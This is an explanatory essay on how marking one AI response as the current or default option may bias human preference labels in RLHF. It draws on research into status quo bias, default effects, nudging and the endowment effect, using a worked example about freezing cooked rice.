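# How presenting an option as the incumbent changes human feedback used to train models

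## How human judgments become training labels, and three ways to present a response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. Developers use it where they cannot write down a formula for success but people can recognize it. For example, most people can pick the clearer of two explanations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that people define the objective and refine it through their feedback, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes it in advance. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five large AI companies have published about the process, calls RLHF a cornerstone of chatbot training, though developers increasingly add judgments made by AI models.

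Annotators, the people whose judgments go into the data, may be contractors, crowdworkers or ordinary users of a chatbot. A developer can show them the same two texts as two anonymous answers, as an existing answer and a proposed replacement, or as a draft that the annotator can edit. In other kinds of decisions, people tend to choose an option more often when it is presented as the current state of affairs, which psychologists and economists call status quo bias. If annotators do the same, some of the preference a developer records for a text is a preference for whichever option was presented as the existing one.

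### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The developer has a language model answer twice. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ. One has six paragraphs on cooling, containers, storage times and reheating. The other has two sentences: "Yes, you can. Cool it quickly first."

An annotator reads two responses to a prompt and picks the shorter one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as a preference label. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be right or both wrong.

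Developers often process the judgments before training on them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them for their ability to spot sensitive content, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. In its 2022 work, Anthropic let annotators say how strongly they preferred a response, then discarded the weakest preferences and, according to Chalkidis, treated the rest as equal.

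The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. If the short rice answer scores 1.5 and the long one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 annotators should pick the short answer. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference. That difference is also the log-odds of picking the short answer, ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

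Training works in the opposite direction. It starts with known choices and looks for scores that make them probable. With the scores above, a recorded choice of the short answer carries a penalty of −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. A recorded choice of the long answer carries a penalty of about 1.31 and changes the scores more. Each score depends only on the prompt and the text of the response, so the formula has no term for how the screen presented the responses. If some annotators picked the long answer because a label called it the current one, training attributes those choices to the answer's text.

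In the last step, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has learned to favor short answers, the chatbot will become terser, even on prompts that no annotator saw. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, making each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, as compared with a fixed copy of the starting model. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so choices that depended on how the responses were presented on the screen also affect the trained model.

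### Two unmarked answers

In a fresh pairwise choice, the annotator sees the long and the short rice answer under neutral names, and nothing marks either as existing or default. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of more than 40,000 such comparisons, collected and released by the chip company Nvidia. For each prompt, two different language models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five annotators judged each pair. They picked one of six grades, from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better, or declared that neither was valid, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the three judgments that agreed most, rounded the result, and excluded tied pairs from reward-model training.

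Even here, annotators may be answering different questions. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defines the helpful answer as the one the annotator personally finds more useful, and its slider from 1 to 8 has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie must still favor one answer. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries labeled by their own opinion, with no external rubric. Nvidia's annotators followed guidelines, and those who judged code had to check that it had enough comments. The word "current" probably sways annotators with a rubric less than those relying on their own taste.

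### An answer and its possible replacement

Now the developer presents the same two answers, with the long one as the current answer (the incumbent) and the short one as a possible replacement (the challenger). The annotator says whether the replacement is better.

The closest case in a mass product is a ChatGPT feature that Cooper and Zafiroglu documented in May 2023 and describe in *Constraining Participation* (2024). When users regenerated an answer, OpenAI asked them whether the new response was better than the original, worse or the same. Of the 526 users surveyed, 62.9% had answered that question, and nearly half of those did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers sought out people who had sent feedback, so these figures do not describe users in general, but the feature was clearly in regular use.

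This comparison is a poor test of status quo bias. People regenerate an answer because something was wrong with it, which pushes them toward the challenger, while status quo bias would push them toward the first answer. Sometimes there was no first answer. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains of having to say whether a response was better or worse when the original was only an error message. Another user, in *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, notes that "better" could refer to speed as easily as to content. Regeneration menus can also complicate the comparison. Dartmouth College's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a chat tool that lets users request a "More Concise" answer or one with added details. A user who asks for a concise version of the long rice answer has stated a preference before seeing the challenger.

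The interface has also changed. In an undated post, *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user reports that regenerating an answer made the earlier one disappear, so people would have to compare the new answer with their memory of the old one. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that by May 2024, OpenAI sometimes showed users two responses and asked them to choose one.

The wording around that choice has varied, at least in the versions users have copied out; OpenAI's own documentation of it is harder to find. One forum post, *Stupid Feature*, quotes a neutral question, "Which response do you prefer?" Another, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the same question after the sentence "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." This second wording mentions a new version but doesn't identify which response came from it. Unless the user can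 guess, it remains a fresh pairwise choice with a distracting opening. Google runs a similar vote in AI Studio, its site for developers. Google's *Feedback* policy lists the data the company records, including the responses on offer, the user's vote and the model behind a response.

Some of this feedback reaches training. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on ChatGPT users' reports of false statements, together with other comparison data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says in general terms that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. Neither source establishes that a "better" or "worse" rating given after regeneration became a preference label.

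### A draft to edit

In an edit presentation, the annotator either sees the long rice answer and may change it, or judges a response that the developer describes as a revision of another. Kaufmann and colleagues list both corrections and comparisons as types of feedback in RLHF. In 2022, Anthropic let its annotators edit a response, and Meta added an editing step for Llama 3.

Writing tools collect edits as a by-product of ordinary use. Cohere's *Sending Feedback*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's language models, gives the example of a suggested email. If the user accepts the suggestion, the programmer reports the response as good. If the user edits it, the programmer reports the response as not good and sends the edited text as the desired response. The original is therefore reported as not good whether the user deletes one comma or rewrites the whole email. If the user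 finds the email mediocre but sends it unchanged, the programmer still reports it as good. The guide also covers a choice between two suggestions, where the preferred one gets a rating of 1 and the other gets a 0.

Unlike the other presentations, editing changes the texts being compared as well as how they are presented. When the annotator cuts the long rice answer down to two sentences, the wording will differ from that of the model's short answer. To keep the texts the same, the developer has to show the model's short answer, call it a revision of the long one, and ask which is better.

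### What makes an answer the incumbent

"Incumbent" bundles together several features that usually arrive at once but need not:

- The developer calls the answer existing or current.
- The developer has selected it in advance, so that it stands if the annotator does nothing.
- The annotator saw it first.
- The annotator chose it on an earlier occasion.
- The annotator knows where it came from, for instance from the model now in use.

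Ticking the long rice answer in advance and labeling it "current" are separate choices, and a form can do either one alone. The distinction matters because annotators would have different reasons for favoring the answer. Leaving a ticked box alone saves effort, while sticking with one's own earlier choice avoids admitting a mistake. An annotator who reads "current answer" may reasonably infer that somebody has already checked it, so favoring it would not obviously be an error.

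Good study designs remove some of these features. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real ones from an online discussion platform. The researchers controlled for position and known source by randomizing the order of each pair and not saying which answer came from AI. But the same page also asked which answer looked more like a real user's, so the students were guessing the source as they gave their preference. Nvidia's data allow a rough check on position. Wang and colleagues found almost no lean toward either side across the whole dataset, with an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3 and a standard deviation of 1.95. But that result concerns left and right placement on a form. When someone has read and used an answer before asking for a replacement, that answer has come first in a stronger sense.

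The annotator's own earlier choice is harder to remove, because some designs depend on it. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI assistants handle private information, annotators first committed to a preference and an explanation. They then read an AI-written comparison of the two responses and could revise their answers. The researchers chose this order to keep the AI analysis from influencing the first judgment, and it does. But when annotators decide on the final label, they have already defended a choice in writing. An unchanged label may reflect either an analysis that confirmed the choice or an annotator's reluctance to back down.

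### What developers disclose about the screen

Outsiders can rarely check which of these features were present when annotators labeled the data for a commercial model. Chalkidis found detailed accounts in the early papers. OpenAI and Anthropic published screenshots, and Meta explained why it chose two-way comparisons for Llama 2. Later documents give much less detail. For the first Gemma model, Google reported little more than that it had collected pairs of preferences from human raters. The companies that described their designs used comparisons and rankings, and Anthropic and Meta also used editing.

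Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the same book, Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to a screen alter what people do. Lambert knows the commercial side of this work well, so the remark carries some weight, but it only identifies a gap in the research and doesn't measure the size of the effects.

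*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) reviews OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward. It argues that RLHF is partly a survey but falls short of survey standards, and that current disclosure is insufficient for outsiders to evaluate deployed models. The paper focuses mainly on how companies select and instruct raters. A survey methodologist would normally also want to see the questionnaire, which in RLHF is the screen shown to raters.

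Calls for disclosure have tended to overlook how responses are presented to raters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommended that developers report their quality checks and how consistent raters are with one another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on whether they disclose the instructions they give to data workers, among other things. The average total score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies.

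### The question

A developer who pools labels from different screens assumes that the same text would get the same label however it was presented. Decision researchers call this assumption description invariance when only the description of the options changes, as when one answer is marked as current, and procedure invariance when the way of asking changes, as when people edit an answer instead of choosing one. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides that accompanies Lambert's book, describes preferences as "context- and framing-dependent," which is a reason to doubt both assumptions.

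In an invented example, 27 of 100 annotators pick the long rice answer in a fresh pairwise choice. When the developer marks that answer as the current one and changes nothing else, 35 of 100 comparable annotators pick it. The incumbent shift is the change in the chance that a response is chosen caused only by marking it as the incumbent, which here is eight percentage points. No published experiment appears to have marked one of two AI responses as the incumbent at random and compared the labels with a blind choice, so estimates of the shift have to come from related tasks, beginning with decades of experiments on how people treat the status quo.

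## What calling an option the status quo, or making it the default, does to choices

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) devised the basic experiment for measuring status quo bias. They gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of invented decisions on subjects such as budgets, investments and jobs. Each question had a neutral version, which just listed the options, and other versions, which described one of those options as the current state of affairs. Each student saw only one version of a question, so the economists could compare groups but couldn't tell which individuals would have chosen differently with another version.

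### One question in detail

In the first question, a highway safety commission must split its budget between safer cars and safer highways. The neutral version offers four splits. In one of the status quo versions, the commission currently spends about 70% on cars and 30% on highways, and the student can keep that split or switch to one of the other three. Of the 28 students who got the neutral version, 5 (18%) chose 70–30. When 70–30 was the current split, 25 of 48 students (52%) chose it.

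| Cars–highways split | Neutral version | As the status quo | When another split was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 18% | 52% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 21% | 37% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 21% | 32% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 39% | 54% | 28% |

So few students answered the neutral version that each answer shifts the result by more than three percentage points, and 70–30 shows the largest gain of the four splits. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also ran the question with only two splits, which is closer to a preference label. There, 53% chose 70–30 over 30–70 in the neutral version, and 62% chose it when it was the status quo. With 34 students in one group and 21 in the other, that nine-point gap could easily be chance. The evidence for a real effect comes from the questionnaire as a whole. The two economists made 66 such comparisons across six questions. In 46 of them, the option was most popular as the status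 quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular when something else was the status quo.

They summed up the results with a straight line:

share as status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

If two options split a neutral vote evenly, the line predicts that whichever one is the status quo would get about 59%. The line can also be written as the neutral share plus 0.17 × (1 − neutral share), which means that, on balance, about one in six of the people who would have chosen something else choose the status quo instead. If 27 of 100 annotators pick the long rice answer in a fresh pairwise choice, the line predicts that about 39 would pick it as the incumbent, an incumbent shift of 12 percentage points.

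That is a large extrapolation from data on business students, and two details of the design may have inflated the line. The status quo option always came first on the list, whereas the economists varied the order in the neutral version. The wording of the options also changed. The option to keep the 70–30 split was "Maintain present budget amounts for the programs," which is easier to read than alternatives such as "Decrease auto program by 10% and raise highway program by like amount." When a developer marks one of two AI responses as current, the wording of the responses doesn't change.

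### The replication

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two experiments, with 311 and 316 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers resemble annotators more closely than MBA students do. The researchers registered their plans in advance, used only the four-option versions, and randomized the order of the options, so the status quo no longer always came first.

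The effect clearly replicated on the budget question in both experiments. Answers to the questions about investments and academic jobs, asked only in the second experiment, mostly differed in the same direction, though many individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The fourth question, about the color of a car the buyer has already ordered, gave little or no support for the effect. In the second experiment, people were less likely to choose silver blue when it was the color on order than when another color was.

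Xiao and colleagues report many of their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing an option when it is the status quo by the odds in the neutral version. The natural logarithm of this ratio is δ, the incumbent shift on the log-odds scale. For investments, the ratios ranged from 1.31 to 1.85, so δ was between 0.27 and 0.62. A shift of that size would raise an option's share of choices from 50% to between 57% and 65%. For jobs, the ratios ranged from 1.75 to 3.26.

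The researchers suggest that the result for car color was different because changing the color takes only a word to the dealer, and the buyer knows exactly what will arrive. A new job means moving house and working with strangers. Swapping one AI response for another is more like changing the color of the car, because switching takes the annotator no effort and both texts are on the screen.

But the person answering loses nothing by changing the budget either, and the budget question showed the strongest effect in the replication. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer a likely reason. The question gives almost no information about what either safety program achieves, so a sensible person might keep the current split on the assumption that somebody chose it for good reason. An annotator who compares two answers about a drug interaction and can't check either is in much the same position. One judging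 which of two birthday poems is funnier probably has less reason to rely on the incumbent label.

The replication is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a labeling screen because people who got a status quo version had to state correctly what the status quo was before they saw the options. Annotators take no such test, and some will not notice the word "current".

### The label alone, and one's own earlier choice

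The questionnaire often gives people more than a label. In the job question, the student already works at one of the colleges and may imagine having friends there. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) tested the label alone in a study of what they called status quo label bias. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), they found that arbitrarily labeling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. The merits of the policies can't explain this result because the label was arbitrary, but people may still have assumed that an existing policy had survived some scrutiny.

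Barber and co-authors tested a similar change in the wording of ballot measures and found shifts of 5 to 8 percentage points, largest among the least informed voters. These shifts are smaller than most of the gains in the budget question and are probably a better starting guess for the effect one word on a labeling screen could have. The estimate may not carry over to annotators, however, because unlike voters they do not have to live with what they choose.

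An option can also become the incumbent because the same person chose it before. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested this by having students act as airline managers. Each student leased planes for one year based on an economic forecast, then leased again for the next year under the opposite forecast, with no charge for switching. If people tend to stick with their first choice, students who saw the bad forecast first should lease fewer planes under the good forecast than students who saw the good forecast first.

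The cleanest test offered the same two fleets in both years. Under a good forecast, 64% of students choosing for the first time picked the large fleet, compared with 57% of those who had already chosen under a bad forecast. The groups had only 28 and 23 members, so the gap could easily be chance. Two other versions produced larger, statistically significant gaps, such as 87% against 66%, but students in those versions had two fleets to choose from in the first year and four in the second, so their options changed as well as their history. In another version, the effect ran opposite to the prediction. These results are weak support for the idea that annotators would stick with a label merely because they had chosen it earlier.

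### Why people keep defaults

A default, such as a response ticked in advance, takes effect if a person does nothing. Psychologists have proposed three main causes of default effects:

- Effort: keeping the default saves the work of switching, and perhaps of thinking.
- Implied recommendation: people take the default as advice from whoever designed the form.
- Reference point: people judge the other options as gains or losses compared with the default.

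Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tried to tell these causes apart in *Partitioning Default Effects*. They asked members of an online panel to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their newly remodeled home. Some people were told the bulbs were incandescent, which are cheap to buy and expensive to run, and others that they were compact fluorescent, which cost more to buy and less to run. The contractor offered to swap them for the other kind with no charge for labor.

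In the first experiment, with 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were. In the second, with 126 people, the figures were 46.5% and 23.6%. Neither experiment had a neutral condition, with neither bulb already in place, so the gap of about 23 points combines a pull toward incandescent bulbs in one group with a pull toward fluorescent bulbs in the other. If the two pulls are equally strong, half the gap is a reasonable guess at how far each shifts choices from a neutral condition.

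The researchers then looked for signs of each cause. People who agreed that they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes were no more likely to keep the default, and neither were people who decided quickly. People who agreed that their chosen option was "easier" were more likely to keep the default in the second experiment but not in the first. The thoughts people wrote down did predict their choice. People tended to start with points in favor of the bulb already installed, and to list more of them.

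This alone would prove little, since people who already prefer a bulb will naturally think of its good points. So in the third experiment, the researchers set the order of the thoughts. Some people had to list the case for the installed bulb first, and others the case for the alternative. The default made a difference of 39 percentage points when the case for the installed bulb came first, but only 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when the case for the alternative did. These figures are rough because each condition had only about 30 people, but the result is good evidence that the order of thoughts contributes to the effect.

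The evidence against the implied-recommendation explanation is weaker because it depends on people knowing, and admitting, that they followed a hint. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Tannenbaum and co-authors in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Trust shouldn't matter if defaults work only through effort or reference points.

### How large default effects are

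Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from default experiments, covering 73,675 people. Each experiment compared an opt-out form, where people get the option unless they refuse it, with an opt-in form, where they have to ask for it. On average, the opt-out form raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In experiments with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. As with the light bulbs, this compares two opposite defaults, so the difference between either one and a neutral form should be smaller.

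The results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. To find out why, the researchers had two coders rate how strongly each experiment's design would trigger each of the three causes. Effects were larger where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a default that people would take as the status quo. How easy it was to keep the default made no measurable difference. The researchers point out that few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch, so this is weak evidence about forms on which switching is a nuisance.

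Publication bias may also make the average of published results too high, because journals are more likely to print experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, though they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

Three years later, Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 results on nudges, a broader class of changes to how people see a choice, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavorable results went unpublished, and found an average of 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, the group that includes defaults, the estimate dropped from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data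 were inconclusive about whether the true average was zero. Keeping only the most precise result from each study raised that estimate to 0.23, and the evidence then favored a real effect by about three to one.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions has little meaning. Maier and co-authors agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was an important issue, and they had already allowed in their original letter that some nudges might work. The dispute continued in May 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues extended the skeptical argument to climate measures in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

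In September, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) responded that the near-zero average depends on the correction methods' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. This criticism is fair, but the post's replacement figures are less helpful because they average only the positive effects. Such an average would be above zero even if nudges did harm as often as good.

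Defaults clearly change some choices, and the light bulb experiments show one way they do it. But the 27-point figure comes from a literature that probably overstates its effects, and it measures the difference in choices between two opposite defaults. Both are reasons not to use it in a model of how annotators behave.

### Close calls, hard questions and long menus

Marking an option as the status quo should matter most when a person has little preference between the options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that status quo bias was weaker when students had a stronger preference, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same pattern. Suppose that marking a response as the incumbent adds 0.34 to the log-odds of choosing it. A response that would have been chosen 50% of the time would then be chosen about 58% of the time, but one that would have been chosen 95% of the time would gain less than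 1.5 percentage points.

An even split among annotators doesn't mean that each person was undecided, so the shift won't necessarily be largest there. Half of them may strongly prefer the short rice answer and the other half the long one, in which case a label would change few choices. A label can also cause a large shift when the neutral vote is lopsided. In the two-option job question, only 26% of students chose one West Coast college under neutral wording, but 79% chose it when they were told they already worked there. Something other than indifference caused that shift, perhaps the imagined cost of moving.

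Annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer an answer are a better sign of a close call, and some developers already collect them. If the incumbent gains mostly when annotators grade one answer only "slightly better" than the other, near ties are probably the reason. In that case, Anthropic's early practice of discarding the weakest preferences would have removed some of the shift, though the company did it for other purposes.

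Questions are often hard because the options are equally good, but a person may also find a question hard because they can't tell which option is better. The label may then be the only information they have, which would explain why ballot wording had the most effect on voters who knew least. Time pressure seems to work in a similar way. White et al. (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. They ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and four pilots.

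Dinner and colleagues found no such relationship, but they only recorded how long people chose to take. Someone may decide quickly because the choice is easy, which would hide the effect of being rushed. Developers who pay by the task give annotators a reason to hurry, so the experiments on short decision times are probably the better guide.

More options also help the incumbent. According to Samuelson and Zeckhauser's line, the status quo gets 59% in an otherwise even contest between two options, and 38.5% in one between four, where each rival gets 20.5%. The gain over an even share is larger with four options because more people would otherwise have chosen something else, and the same fraction of them stay with the status quo. Most preference labels compare two responses, where the gain is smallest. The risk is greater when annotators rank many responses at once, as OpenAI's contractors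 did for InstructGPT, if one of those responses is marked as the incumbent.

### Which causes could reach a paid annotator

Some of the strongest reasons for keeping the status quo don't apply to annotators who judge an answer without having to use it. In 1986, Harvard employees who had joined a health plan before 1980 were roughly two to four times as likely to be in the old Blue Cross plan as new members of the same age. Changing plans can mean leaving a trusted doctor and reading pages of conditions, but an annotator who prefers the challenger faces no comparable burden.

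Regret should also be weaker, because annotators seldom learn what became of the answer they chose. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected regret to matter when a person would later find out that a change had turned out badly, as with an investment. Annotators may still worry about being marked wrong. If a supervisor checks labels against an answer key and the annotator suspects that the key favors current answers, choosing the incumbent is safer. Commitment to an earlier decision can matter only if the annotator made one, for example by labeling the same pair before.

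None of this rules out an incumbent shift. The MBA students and the Mechanical Turk workers didn't have to live with their highway budgets either, yet both groups favored the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that real decisions should show more bias than their questionnaire because they come with habits and commitments. By the same reasoning, any bias on a questionnaire must come from causes that don't require a personal stake.

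Effort is one reason people keep a default. A form that requires a click on one response or the other removes the advantage of a pre-ticked box, but raters still have to read the responses. Someone who has read a six-paragraph current answer and found it acceptable may only skim the proposed replacement.

An implied recommendation could influence annotators more than most people, because annotators are trying to give the developer what it asked for. The recommendation could also favor the alternative to the incumbent, since the words "proposed replacement" may suggest that the company hopes to do better. Which response seems recommended will depend on the instructions, so a developer can't assume that choices will shift in the same direction in two labeling projects.

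The order in which people think about the options can favor the incumbent even when switching takes no effort and nobody reads the label as advice. If the screen describes the long rice answer as the one in place, the annotator may think first about its merits and only then consider the short one. Dinner and colleagues' third experiment suggests testing this by having annotators write down the case for the challenger first and seeing whether the incumbent loses its advantage. Psychologists have usually explained this kind of preference by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and have tested that explanation mostly on people who own what they are judging.

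## The endowment effect and the dispute over what causes it

The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more highly when they own it than when they don't. Economists usually measure it by giving people small objects and then offering to swap or buy them. These experiments produced the leading theory of why people favor the status quo. Most annotators don't own what they judge, and labeling an option "current" creates a weaker tie to it than ownership does. The experiments apply more directly to some people who give feedback on AI responses, such as a user who wrote an email and must decide whether to replace it with a chatbot's version.

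### A mug or a chocolate bar

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports an experiment with three classes at the University of Victoria. The 76 students in the first class each received a coffee mug and kept it while they filled in a questionnaire. An experimenter then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to swap it for the mug. Students who wanted to trade held up a piece of colored paper, and the experimenters made the exchange on the spot. The 87 students in the second class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. The 55 in the third class started with neither and chose one.

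In the third class, 56% picked the mug. Of the students who had a mug, 89% kept it, while 10% of those who had chocolate traded it for a mug. Starting with the mug raised the log-odds of ending up with one by about 1.85, and starting with the chocolate lowered them by about 2.4. Both shifts are much larger than those Xiao and colleagues found when they called an investment the status quo.

The third class corresponds to a fresh pairwise choice, which the light bulb experiments lacked. It let Knetsch see that owners of each object moved away from the neutral result. However, Knetsch gave everyone in a class the same object, and the students traded in view of one another. If some of them held back because their neighbors did, the 76 students provide less evidence than 76 independent decisions would.

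Knetsch also tested trades between chocolate and money. Students who owned chocolate bars named the fewest dollars they would accept for them, and students who owned dollar bills named the fewest bars they would accept. On average, the students who owned chocolate valued it at about $1.83, and those who owned money valued it at about $0.90.

### Markets for mugs

Some economists thought the effect would vanish in a market, where people can learn from repeated trades. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell and let the rest buy them. Chance decided who got a mug, so about half the owners should have valued theirs less than the typical buyer did, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have sold. The four rounds of trading produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 sales. The typical owner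 wanted at least $5.25, and the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75.

Before the mugs, the same students had traded tokens under the same rules. Each student's form stated how much the experimenter would pay that student for a token, and the amounts varied. The students made 12, 11 and 10 token sales in three rounds, almost exactly as predicted. Over the first four experiments in the series, token sales reached 91% of the predicted number, while sales of mugs, pens and other goods reached 31%. Ownership evidently matters less when people hold a thing only to exchange it. Annotators are in a similar position, since they judge answers they will never use.

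Another experiment in the series separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to pay. The researchers randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers owned a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Buyers said at which prices they would buy one. Choosers did not own a mug and chose between a mug and the money at each price.

| Group | Typical (median) value of a mug |
|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 |
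| Choosers | $3.12 |
| Buyers | $2.87 |

Sellers and choosers had the same options, because each would leave with either a mug or some cash. Yet sellers valued the mug at more than twice as much as choosers did. Buyers, who had to spend their own money, valued it about as much as choosers did, so most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from owners' reluctance to give up the mug. When the researchers repeated the experiment with price tags left on the mugs, sellers again valued them at twice as much as choosers did, $7.00 against $3.50.

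### Gains and losses from a reference point

In 1991, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a mathematical model that explains the gap through loss aversion, with gains and losses measured from a reference point. The seller's reference point includes the mug, so selling means losing it, whereas the chooser's does not, so taking the money only means passing up a gain. The idea began in Kahneman and Tversky's earlier work on gambles, and a training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimization is also named after that work.

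The model treats each attribute of an option separately. In a simple form:

value = gains − λ × losses

Here λ is the weight on losses. In a review, *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (1991), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler put it at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. A meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, by Brown, Imai and co-authors (2024), found an average between 1.8 and 2.1. Those estimates come mostly from choices involving money, so they don't directly measure how an annotator weighs the loss of a paragraph.

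Suppose an annotator values the two rice answers as follows, in arbitrary units:

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Short | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In a fresh pairwise choice, the annotator compares each answer with having no answer. Everything counts as a gain and both answers total 4, so the annotator is indifferent. Suppose the developer then marks the long answer as the incumbent. If the annotator adopts it as the reference point, switching to the short answer gains 2 units of brevity and loses 2 of detail. With λ = 2, the value of switching is 2 − (2 × 2) = −2, so the annotator keeps the long answer. Switching would have to gain 4 units of brevity to make up for the 2 lost units of detail. If the developer marks the short answer instead, switching gains 2 units of detail and loses 2 of brevity, so the annotator keeps the short answer.

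The same arithmetic gives a formula for the incumbent shift. Call what the challenger adds G and what it takes away L. In a fresh pairwise choice, the challenger's advantage is G − L. Against an incumbent, it is G − λL. The difference between them is (λ − 1)L. If units of value are log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then:

δ = (λ − 1) × L

In the rice example δ is 2, which would cut the short answer's chance from 50% to 12%. The units are invented, so 12% is not a forecast, but whatever the units, the shift depends only on how much value the challenger removes, not on how much it adds. A replacement that only corrects a wrong storage time removes nothing of value, so loss aversion predicts no shift. A replacement that rewrites the whole answer could face a large shift, even if annotators are evenly split in a fresh pairwise choice. If loss aversion is the cause, no single δ will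 fit every pair of responses.

The reference point need not be one of the options. Kahneman and colleagues describe a question about two jobs, one with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, the other more sociable but with a 60-minute commute. Some people read that their current job, which was ending, was isolated but ten minutes away. Of these, 70% chose the job with the 20-minute commute. Among others, who read that their current job was very sociable but involved 80 minutes of commuting a day, 33% chose the job with the 20-minute commute. Reading a long current answer could similarly influence an annotator who must then pick between two possible replacements for it.

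People may weigh losses of safety far more heavily than losses of money. In a study that the review describes, shoppers examined a can of insecticide that cost $10 and carried small risks of injury. Those without young children would pay an average of $3.78 more to eliminate two of those risks. When the researchers asked how large a discount would persuade them to accept a slight increase in both, 77% refused to buy the can at any price. Kahneman and colleagues think ordinary loss aversion can't explain so large a difference, and suggest that people feel more responsible for a risk they accept than for one they fail to remove. An annotator may likewise hesitate to approve a shorter answer that drops a warning, even if the warning would have mattered little to them in a fresh pairwise choice.

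### Did people misunderstand the task?

Experimenters often ask an owner to name the lowest price they would accept for a mug, then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the one they named, the owner sells at the drawn price. Owners do best by naming what the mug is worth to them, because their answer can't change the price they get. But people who are used to haggling may ask for too much when they sell and offer too little when they buy. That would create a gap between selling and buying prices even if owning the mug didn't change how much people valued it.

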